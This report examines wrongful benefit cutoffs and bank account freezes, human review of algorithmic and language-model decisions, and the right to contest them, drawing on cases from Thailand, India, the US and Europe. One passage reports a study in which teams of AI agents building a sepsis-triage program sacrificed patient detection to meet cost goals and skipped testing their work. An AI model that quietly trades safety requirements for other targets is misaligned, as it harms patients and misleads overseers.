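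Thai authorities suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). They said this was not a significant increase. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, reports in *Stopping the getaway car* that three million accounts were suspended in the first half of 2025. That would be about 115,000 a week, more than eleven times the September rate, so the two figures may count different things. The digital economy minister had earlier put the total at over 1.66 million, according to The Pattaya News (2025). None of these totals separates innocent people from criminals.

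Officials offered only weak evidence that most of the freezes were justified. They reviewed over 100 cases on 14 September and unblocked only 11 accounts. Officials said most of the accounts stayed frozen because they had a direct link to the stolen money, but the shopkeeper with the refrigerator also has a direct link, so such a link doesn't prove that a customer took part in the scam. Separately, more than 1,300 people had asked the anti-scam centre to unblock an account. About 300 of them supplied the necessary information, and only 10% of those succeeded. The other 1,000 or so had not sent enough information for a decision, so their cases can't be used to judge whether the freezes were justified.

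The central bank told banks to release an innocent customer's account within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Banks also had to notify customers by text message or in their banking app. Officials said the measure held only the suspicious amount, for no more than seven days, and was never meant to freeze a whole account. However, some customers had reported losing access to everything.

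In August 2026 the Thai government announced draft rules that are much harsher on anyone it identifies as the owner of a mule account. Every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts and refuse to open new ones. Banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had reported a crime, according to Thairath's *Government Advances Crackdown on Mule Accounts to Expedite Victims Refunds via AMLO* (2026). Victims could apply for refunds without waiting for a court order.

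Freezing accounts earlier could save much of the money that now disappears in the 20 hours before a report, but it means acting on less evidence. Under the 2025 changes, a wrongly flagged vendor should lose access only to the disputed payment and could still use the rest of the account to pay suppliers. A person wrongly identified as a mule under the draft rules would have no working bank account anywhere until officials corrected the mistake. A government spokesperson acknowledged that innocent people may be affected and told them to call a hotline.

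### India freezes whole accounts over small sums

When a victim complains, Indian police also trace the money from one account to the next and tell banks to freeze accounts it passed through. In 2026 Arjun Peethambaran asked the Gujarat High Court to unfreeze the account he used for his salary, rent and loan payments. Investigators had linked it to two cybercrime complaints because of payments of ₹500 and ₹600, about $12 in total, though nobody had accused him of a crime.

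In *Arjun Kuruveetil Peethambaran Versus The Police Inspector & Ors* (2026), the Gujarat High Court accepted that investigators may freeze accounts, but found it disproportionate to freeze a man's salary because of ₹1,100. It told the bank to place a lien, or hold, on that amount and let him use the rest.

A street food seller's account was frozen over an even smaller payment, a disputed ₹105, or just over a dollar. A judgment published by Court Kutchehry, an Indian legal website, limited the freeze to that amount. Until then, his customers' electronic payments went into the frozen account, so each one added to the money he could not use, according to the text on Legitquest. The owner of a plant nursery in Faridabad lost the use of his account for over a year after a customer paid him ₹150, according to The Mainstream's *High Court ruling offers relief to small traders* (2026).

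These traders could not have protected themselves by being more careful. India's instant payment system, UPI, lets strangers pay by phone, and vendors cannot check who they are, as a court observed in a June 2026 ruling reported by SCC Online.

Banks sometimes freeze a whole account when police have asked them to hold only part of the money. In a case before the Karnataka High Court (2026), investigators had specified a limited sum, but the bank froze everything. The court said the bank should have held only that sum. In Peethambaran's case, by contrast, the bank said it had followed the investigators' instructions. A student told the Delhi High Court (2026) that his bank had informed him of a hold of ₹21,674 but blocked his entire account. He said the money was payment for his mother's decorating work.

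If the account contains enough, holding only the disputed amount keeps that money safe for the victim as well as a full freeze does. Freezing the rest makes sense if the owner may be an accomplice, because the other deposits could be stolen too. To justify that, police need some evidence about the owner, and a single small payment provides very little.

India's Home Ministry issued a new procedure for these cases on 2 January 2026. It was meant to fix a situation that a lawyer described in LiveLaw's *Problem With CFCFRMS*, in which the bank says it can do nothing, the police officer rarely answers the phone, and the fraud victim can't get the held money either. In August the Supreme Court told India's central bank to write a further procedure for mule accounts, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court asks RBI to prepare SOP for dealing with mule accounts* (2026).

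Courts were still hearing cases about whole-account freezes in November. The Himachal Pradesh High Court ordered a bank to lift one on a local official's salary account (webindia123, *Himachal High Court directs SBI to lift complete debit freeze*, 2026). The Allahabad High Court asked the national government to find a solution for people whose accounts stay frozen indefinitely after criminals misuse their details (Upadhyay, *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing*, 2026). Court cases cannot show how common these freezes are, because few people will hire a lawyer over an account with little money in it.

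### The banks' defence

Banks argue that they have little choice because the law requires them to monitor customers and report suspicions, and a warning could give a criminal time to empty the account. According to Chambers' *Financial Crime 2026* (2026), India's Kerala High Court accepted this reasoning. The court recognised that only banks can easily monitor and prevent fraudulent transactions, and allowed them to freeze a suspicious account without notice as long as they then tell the customer.

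According to BioCatch, scammers took more than 6 billion baht (about $188 million) from people in Thailand in the second quarter of 2025. Thai authorities were receiving over 1,000 new fraud reports a day that September. A freeze may be a victim's only chance of getting money back, but neither figure measures how much money the freezes saved.

Banks' reports do help investigators. Over two years, more than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Some of those filings may have had little to do with the crime, because they include routine reports of cash transactions over $10,000. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million of these routine reports in the 2024 fiscal year, and 4.7 million reports of suspicious activity. Investigators might also have found some of the crimes without the filings.

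Banks collect so many suspicions because they have a duty to report them, but that duty does not explain why the bank in the Karnataka case froze a whole account when investigators had specified a limited sum. It also did not require Bank of America to reject fraud victims' claims without looking at them. The bank had dropped the investigation that the law required.

Governments may soon make missed fraud more expensive for banks. On 30 November 2026, India's Supreme Court asked the central bank to consider strengthening its planned rules on banks' liability for failing to detect suspicious transactions, according to Roy's *Digital arrest scams*. Stricter rules would give banks a stronger reason to catch scammers, but also to risk freezing the wrong account if they don't have to pay for that mistake.

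## Does human review prevent wrongful cutoffs, and what changes when AI agents do the reviewing?

HMRC, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency and the bank that closed an imam's mosque account all assured people that, although software may have picked out the case, a person made the decision. Human review protects people only if the reviewer can spot a mistake and is free to act on it. In experiments, people who check a computer's advice often accept wrong advice and also reject some correct advice. They seem to do better when they have information about the case that the computer lacks.

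Some organisations now use language models to draft advice or rulings for a person to check, so the quality of that check matters more.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an official reviews the case of the woman whose account holds her mother's £17,000. To save her benefit, he needs the authority to overrule the match. He also needs information beyond the balance, such as whose bills the account pays, and enough time to look at it. His managers must not penalise him for disagreeing, for instance by counting every overruled match against his targets.

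The Dutch data protection authority says reviewers must have the authority to override an algorithm, and time pressure or an unclear interface can affect their decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. In its July 2025 guidance, the regulator also says reviewers should consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*. But ICO (2026), a draft assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, cites evidence that organisations involve people inconsistently.

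In the cases described so far, reviewers usually lacked at least one of these things. Australian officers gained the legal authority to spare people in 2022, but their process had no step for using it. Bank analysts can clear an alert, but they may fear blame if the customer turns out to be a criminal.

The DWP's process for Universal Credit advances removes one source of pressure by hiding the risk score from staff. Other agencies could do the same wherever the reviewer doesn't need the score. This is harder with data matching, because the reviewer has to see the mismatch to resolve it.

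### What caseworkers did with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's result even when there is reason to doubt it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested for it with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP food aid but do not decide claims.

Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and chose which would be wrong, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

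On the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they gave these shares of correct answers:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Most caseworkers answered easy questions correctly unless they saw a wrong suggestion. This result comes from only four questions, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on the others. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion scored below the 20% to 25% they would have gotten by guessing.

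The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Even so, the chatbots helped on average. The control group got 49% of all its questions right, while caseworkers with the worst chatbots got 57% and those with the best got 76%. But the best chatbots were at least 96% accurate. The caseworkers who used them would have scored about 20 points higher by accepting every suggestion, because they rejected more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

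If an official wrongly accepts a finding that someone is ineligible, an entitled person loses their income, whereas wrongly rejecting such a finding costs the agency money.

The test may understate how well caseworkers perform at work. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and the caseworkers said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Officials who decide SNAP claims have more training in the program's rules, but they may have far more cases and less time.

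Other research also suggests that expertise and motivation affect how prone people are to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weak evidence of the bias or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. Both groups showed the opposite bias, distrust of the machine's advice, about 45% of the time.

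How often reviewers overrule a system also depends on how much work it takes to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If an official can approve a suspension with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, the form encourages suspensions.

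People may also trust software too much because it only applies written rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Dutch caseworkers believe their software simply "implements the law" and so don't notice that its data are out of date. In a real case in Michigan, staff accepted fraud findings based on averaged wages.

### Can a human check make a bad system more acceptable?

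Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on it. Green argues that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people usually can't. The promise of oversight makes officials and the public comfortable with algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the frontline worker who approved the result instead of on the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

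One of Green's experiments supports the first step. He and Yiling Chen gave people a defendant's file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to make a pretrial decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review those reasons before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones.

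The best reply to Green comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers saw an algorithm's predictions when choosing what to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers investigated more of the children at greatest risk, but they did not simply follow the predictions. In simulations, workers and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone.

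Another child welfare study, by Maria De-Arteaga and two co-authors, suggests why this can work. The system they studied sometimes miscalculated the information behind its risk scores. Staff could look up the correct records and did not have to follow the score, which helped them avoid the system's mistakes, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020).

These studies show that human review can work, but not that it works wherever a policy requires it. The child protection workers had their own information and the freedom to use it, unlike an official who sees only a travel record and a suspension button. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, and Grimon and Mills show that an agency can produce it. A benefits agency could run a cheaper test by slipping cases with known mistakes into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

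### Where language models draft and people sign

In Nevada, a language model can draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee called a referee holds the hearing. The tool, run by Google, then uses the evidence and the relevant law to write a ruling, which the referee must approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The referee makes the final decision and, unlike many reviewers, has heard the witnesses in person.

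The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct 90% of the time. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The head of the employment agency said the agency had fixed both problems.

If one draft in ten were wrong, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 60 of them, 40 people or employers would still get a wrong ruling. To judge whether the tool makes things worse, Nevada would also need to know how often referees make mistakes when they write rulings themselves. It could also track how often referees change a draft. If they changed only 1% of drafts when tests had found 10% to be wrong, they would be missing most of the mistakes.

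The time savings also depend on the case. The tool takes about five minutes and human review another 10 to 30, so a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours, so the tool can slow down the simplest cases. It saves the most time on complicated cases, where a referee who once spent three hours working out the answer would spend half an hour checking the tool's. Mistakes are probably also hardest to see in those cases.

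It is unclear how much time Nevada has saved. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the employment agency's own award entry, says the tool cut turnaround times by up to 75%. But in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, so that figure probably did not come from live cases. A later opinion piece, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, says the agency has since started using the tool and that people who appeal can't opt out.

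A chatbot in Los Angeles advises nonprofit caseworkers like those in the SNAP experiment. Neither the chatbot nor the caseworkers decide claims. Gosciak and colleagues found that it answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words. An agent that writes letters or rulings has to do the second, harder task. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over the course of a 14-week pilot.

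There is less evidence about banks. Researchers have studied how language models could sort money-laundering alerts, but these studies don't show how many banks use such models or whether any bank lets one close an alert without an analyst. Using agents wouldn't change the banks' incentives. If a bank tells an agent that missing a launderer is far worse than losing a small customer, the agent will probably recommend closing too many accounts, just as a cautious analyst would.

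### Written reasons and what they are worth

A risk score gives a reviewer only a number, but a language model can write out reasons for every case. A claimant who reads "your savings are above £16,000" knows what to disprove, and the official notice is often the only explanation of a decision that anyone outside the agency sees. A second program can also check the reasons against the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system built to do this for California's food benefit, using 50 contested decisions.

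However, the reasons may not describe how the model reached its result, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any decision. Green notes that even explanations with no basis can increase people's trust. A fluent letter might therefore make a reviewer less likely to catch a mistake.

An agency can test an agent's stated reasons by changing the facts of a case, as journalists did with Rotterdam's score. If an agent gives a missing bank statement as its reason for refusing a claim, the agency can add the statement and run the case again. If the agent still refuses and gives a new reason, the missing statement did not decide the case. The agency can also change only the claimant's name or nationality to see whether the result changes.

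### Cheaper checks and shared mistakes

If an agent can read a file in minutes, an agency can run checks that it used to skip. New Zealand's ministry could have had an agent sort the replies that piled up unread, and HMRC could have had one check every family's payroll record before it stopped a payment.

But an agency can also use cheaper checks to investigate more people, which could increase wrongful cutoffs even if each check is more accurate. Suppose it checks 10,000 people a year and wrongly cuts off 2% of them, or 200. If an AI agent halves the error rate and lets the agency afford to check 100,000 people, it wrongly cuts off 1,000, five times as many.

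Copies of the same model also tend to share mistakes. If 100 caseworkers each misunderstand a different rule, a claimant may get a better answer from another caseworker. But a model that handles every case and misapplies the rule on student income may reject every student whose case depends on that rule, and a second review by the same model is unlikely to catch the mistake. Once someone notices, the agency can correct all of these cases together, as it can with a faulty fixed rule.

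Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of wrong decisions, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). If each reviewer misses 10%, both miss only 1% when their misses are independent. If *r* is 0.8, both miss 8.2%, so adding the second reviewer only lowers the share of wrong decisions missed from 10% to 8.2%. Using a different model for the second review may help, but only if it misses different errors.

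*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that older ideas about oversight assume software produces a result and a person then receives it. An AI agent may also choose which documents to open and summarise them for the reviewer. If it overlooks a letter from the claimant's doctor, the reviewer may never learn that the letter exists. Reviewers therefore need access to the original file and time to read it.

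### When several agents share a case

An agency might divide a case among AI agents, with one gathering records, another calculating the award and a third writing the letter. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent using the same model. The study tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and the tasks were building software and writing consulting proposals, not deciding benefits.

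In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible to see which one the agents would sacrifice. One agent worked alone, while the teams had a manager and eight programmers.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis patients caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. An agency therefore can't assume that a team is safe because it did well on another task, or because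 a single agent using the same model is safe.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. One weakness is that a language model labelled the behaviours with the outcome of each attempt already available to it. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

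Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent was responsible for meeting them and had the power to change anyone's work.

Human organisations have the same problem, as DEWR's policy staff and lawyers did with Australia's amended law on cancellations. If an agency divided benefit cases between AI agents, the study suggests it should make one of them, or preferably a person, responsible for deciding whether the claimant should lose the money at all.

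### Measures that don't depend on a reviewer

An agency or bank can also limit the harm from a wrong decision before anyone reviews it.

| Measure | How it helps | Main drawback | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before suspension | People can answer before they lose money | Ineligible people are paid for longer | HMRC's second rollout, but it changed several things at once |
| Holding only the disputed sum | The customer can use the rest of the account | An accomplice could move other stolen money | Court orders in India and new rules in Thailand, but no measured results |
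| Capped rollout | A mistake reaches fewer people | Savings arrive later | Amsterdam's pilot revealed problems that testing had missed |
| Minimum payment during checks | People can still buy essentials | The agency may not recover money paid to ineligible people | Arithmetic, not trial results |

Notice works only if people receive it and can prove their case in time. Better evidence supports having the agency check records it can already see before stopping a payment, as HMRC did with payroll records in its pilot.

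Capped rollouts have the best evidence of the four. Amsterdam's pilot revealed new bias in time for the city to drop the model. But a pilot protects people only if the agency then uses the process it tested. HMRC changed its process after its pilot, so the full rollout was the first real test of the new version.

The cap need not be large, because a random sample of 400 cases is usually enough to estimate the share of entitled people to within about 5 percentage points. HMRC opened 13 times that many enquiries in its busiest week. But the agency has to wait until nearly all 400 cases close, because the first to close may not be typical, as HMRC's early results showed.

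A minimum payment reduces the damage from a wrong suspension, though it doesn't prevent one. Suppose an agency suspends 1,000 households, half of them entitled, and pays each £50 a week for the eight weeks it takes to review their cases. The payments to entitled households cost nothing extra in the end, because the agency would owe them that money as arrears. The 500 ineligible households receive £200,000, some of which the agency may recover, so it loses at most £400 for each entitled household it protects. If only one household in ten were entitled, that maximum would rise to £3,600, so a minimum payment makes most sense when the check that triggers suspensions is often wrong.

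## Who can contest the loss of a benefit?

When an agency misses its own mistake, the person who lost the money has to get it corrected. Contestability, the practical ability to do this, requires more than a right of appeal. A claimant has to know about the decision, learn the reason for it and see the evidence, and she needs something to live on while she waits. Someone must then have the power to reverse the decision, and the agency must compensate her for the loss.

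| What a challenge needs | What happened without it |
| --- | --- |
| Notice | Michigan failed to notify people properly of fraud findings in 2014, so many could not appeal in time |
| Reasons | Idaho told disabled people that their care budgets had fallen, but not why |
| Access to the evidence | Idaho kept a key assessment booklet out of its appeal hearings, so people could not prove scoring errors |
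| Payment during the challenge | A suspended UK claimant can go unpaid for a long time without a decision to appeal |
| Someone able to reverse the decision | Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back, but could not raise a budget |
| Redress | By April 2026 HMRC had compensated only 51 of the thousands of parents it wrongly suspended |

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that most laws on automated decisions deal only with reasons. A person told "your risk score was 0.73" has an explanation but can't check whether the score is right.

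### Proving a mistake or changing your circumstances

Someone who gets a bad decision can contest it by trying to show that it was wrong, or can change her circumstances to get a better one next time, which computer scientists call "recourse". Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the two by whether the person is trying to change a past decision or a future one. A loan applicant who pays off a credit card to qualify is using recourse. If the lender has confused her with someone else, she needs to contest the decision.

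Many automated explanations help only with recourse. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have altered the result. The woman with her mother's £17,000 might learn that she would have kept her Universal Credit if the account had held £1,000 less. This is true but does not help her show that the money was never hers.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, formally distinguish decisions that are wrong about the person from decisions that are wrong about the evidence, mostly using loans as their example. Applied to benefits, let *y* be 1 if a claimant is ineligible and 0 if she is entitled. The agency cannot observe *y* directly, so it uses recorded facts *x* to estimate the probability *p*(*x*) that she is ineligible, and stops her payment if *p*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*. The decision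 is wrong about the person if it stops an entitled claimant's payment or continues an ineligible claimant's. It is wrong about the evidence if the true probability, given her true facts, is on the other side of *τ*.

They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- A recorded fact is wrong, such as a flight that the claimant never took.
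- The system ignored a decisive fact, such as whose money is in the account.
- Other models that are just as well supported by the data give a different answer for the same person.

An ordinary claimant could find the first two kinds, but only the agency or an expert could produce the third. Freiesleben and colleagues also show that common explanation methods reveal at most that a model makes mistakes on some cases similar to the claimant's, which is a weak reason to overturn the decision in her case.

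Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose a limited number of changes to test. Stewart proposes up to 50 tests, run on the version of the system that made the decision. For fraud detection, licensed representatives would run the tests so that cheats could not learn from them how to avoid being caught. These tests could show that a score depends on someone's nationality. They would not help the woman with £17,000, because they would only confirm the £16,000 limit, and she needs an official who will read her mother's bills.

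### The American right to a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give people a hearing before ending their welfare payments. Otherwise, an eligible person might lose the means to live while waiting to prove her case. The Court required notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who explains the result. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one.

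Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend this right to a man who was losing his disability benefit. It reasoned that his benefit did not depend on financial need, that the decision rested mostly on medical documents, and that he would get arrears if he won. The case created a test with three factors:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help.
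3. What the safeguard would cost the government.

Judges do not calculate this exactly, but an invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose a wrongful cut costs a disabled person $6,000 in care, and a hearing would lower the chance of a wrongful cut from 15% to 5%. The hearing would save an average of $600 per person, so a cost of $400 would be easy to justify. If the chance of a mistake were only 1% without a hearing, the hearing could save at most $60 per person. When an agency has never measured its error rate, the court has to guess at the second factor.

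The legal scholar Danielle Citron applied this test to software in "Technological Due Process" (2008). Programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which in effect changed the law without the public process new rules normally need. Citron proposed that systems record the rules and facts behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer. She also argued that courts should count a safeguard's value to everyone the software affects. An expert's examination of the code might cost $200,000, which is far more than any one person's benefit but only about $56 each when spread over 3,600 people.

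### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare notified some of them that it was cutting their care budgets. The cuts were as large as 42% and came without explanation, according to a complaint published by ACLU of Idaho (2019), the civil liberties group that represented the recipients. The department said the reasons were trade secrets, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

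The group sued in January 2012. A federal court stopped the cuts, and in 2015 an appeals court agreed that the notices were inadequate because they did not give the reasons budgets had fallen. The state had to disclose the formula, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what the disclosure revealed.

An assessor visited each person and recorded how much help they needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet. Software then adjusted a fixed starting sum for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for where she lived, among other adjustments. The benchmark budget had previously been $54,965, according to Courthouse News Service.

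The department had set these amounts using 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The department argued that this was still a statistically adequate sample. But a large sample reduces only random error, and these records were also skewed, because one region had lost many more records than its size would suggest. The judge added that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

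The department itself estimated that its formula gave too little to as many as 10% or 15% of people. It replied that the average person spent less than their budget, but that is not evidence about the people who needed more. It had never checked how many budgets were too low, and it had not updated the formula every year, although it knew it should. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the formula during the lawsuit.

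Staff used to reconsider budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People who ask for a review probably have worse budgets than most, so the formula wasn't necessarily wrong 62% of the time. The state had abolished this step, leaving people with a weaker appeal. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a term that no law or regulation defined, and the manager did not have to give reasons for refusing.

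The assessment booklet mattered because a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department kept it out of hearings because its publisher feared losing money if people copied it. The judge weighed that fear under the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of wrongful cuts outweighed it. Disclosing only the pages needed and limiting their use could protect the publisher's interests.

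He ruled that the unreliable formula itself violated the Constitution and ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve and test the formula. The department also had to define "health and safety", give reasons for refusals and let people use the booklet on appeal. Before confirming any cut, it had to find someone competent who would help the person appeal.

The department settled and promised a new formula, but it missed a June 2022 deadline. It had chosen a new assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that a court ruled in August 2023 that hiding the manual from participants would be unconstitutional. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho,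 and the department had to start again.

In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt, mainly because it had decided to delay the new system without asking him for more time. He accepted that it had made serious efforts, and wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise reforms like this. A paper in the records of the Idaho Legislature (2026) instead attributes the delay to new concerns that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised in spring 2022. The dispute over the manual did delay the replacement, but keeping the new assessment secret too would have repeated the fault that lost the department the case.

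In September 2025 the state was still choosing an assessment, and the plaintiffs still lack the fair formula they were promised. They have kept their care, however. Until the new system is in place, people keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The department also pays trained helpers to assist with appeals.

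### Arkansas brings its formula back

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups and set the hours for each group. Seven people sued in January 2017, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. They said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017).

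The state called the formula "much more objective" than nurses, who might show favouritism, according to Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the lawsuit had exposed two mistakes in the formula. A contractor had installed a version that did not account for problems caused by diabetes, and the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours.

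In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen banned the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, not because of these faults, according to the Associated Press (2018). The state could fix this by readopting the same formula through the proper procedure, and it quickly passed an emergency rule to do so. A week after his first order, Griffen again told the state to stop and summoned its lawyers to explain why they were not in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The state's Supreme Court overturned his contempt order in April 2019.

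The state also had limited room to change course. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency wrote that it would not approve a return to nurses' discretion. The newspaper also reported that state legislators let the formula's rules go forward, although a subcommittee chairman said it was "not the system we want". Arkansas abandoned the formula after the lawsuits and a public outcry. Pi and colleagues note that the state had given the plaintiffs back pay while resisting an audit.

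The cases ended differently partly because they rested on different legal grounds. Idaho's plaintiffs showed that the formula was unreliable, so the state could not lawfully keep it as it was. Arkansas's plaintiffs won by challenging how the state had adopted its formula, which was faster to prove but left open whether the formula was accurate.

### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene. Benefits agencies usually rely on a law, which must include its own suitable safeguards.

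An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

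The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling could also apply to benefits. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency defended its risk score by saying that a human investigator always made the final decision. Under the ruling, that defence may not be enough if the investigator relies heavily on the score. A claimant would still have to show that the result affected her seriously, which is easier if she lost her benefit than if the agency only checked her claim.

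In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data. The company could not refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret, but had to let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, weak grounds for overturning a decision.

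Dutch campaigners used human rights law to challenge SyRI, a government system that combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state refused to disclose the risk model because fraudsters might adapt to it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The campaigners did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and the government did not appeal.

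The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. It also classifies credit scoring as high-risk, but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. A bank's fraud model can therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties even if it leads the bank to freeze an account. The entry on benefits has no such exemption, though it is less clear whether a model that only selects claims for investigation counts as deciding eligibility.

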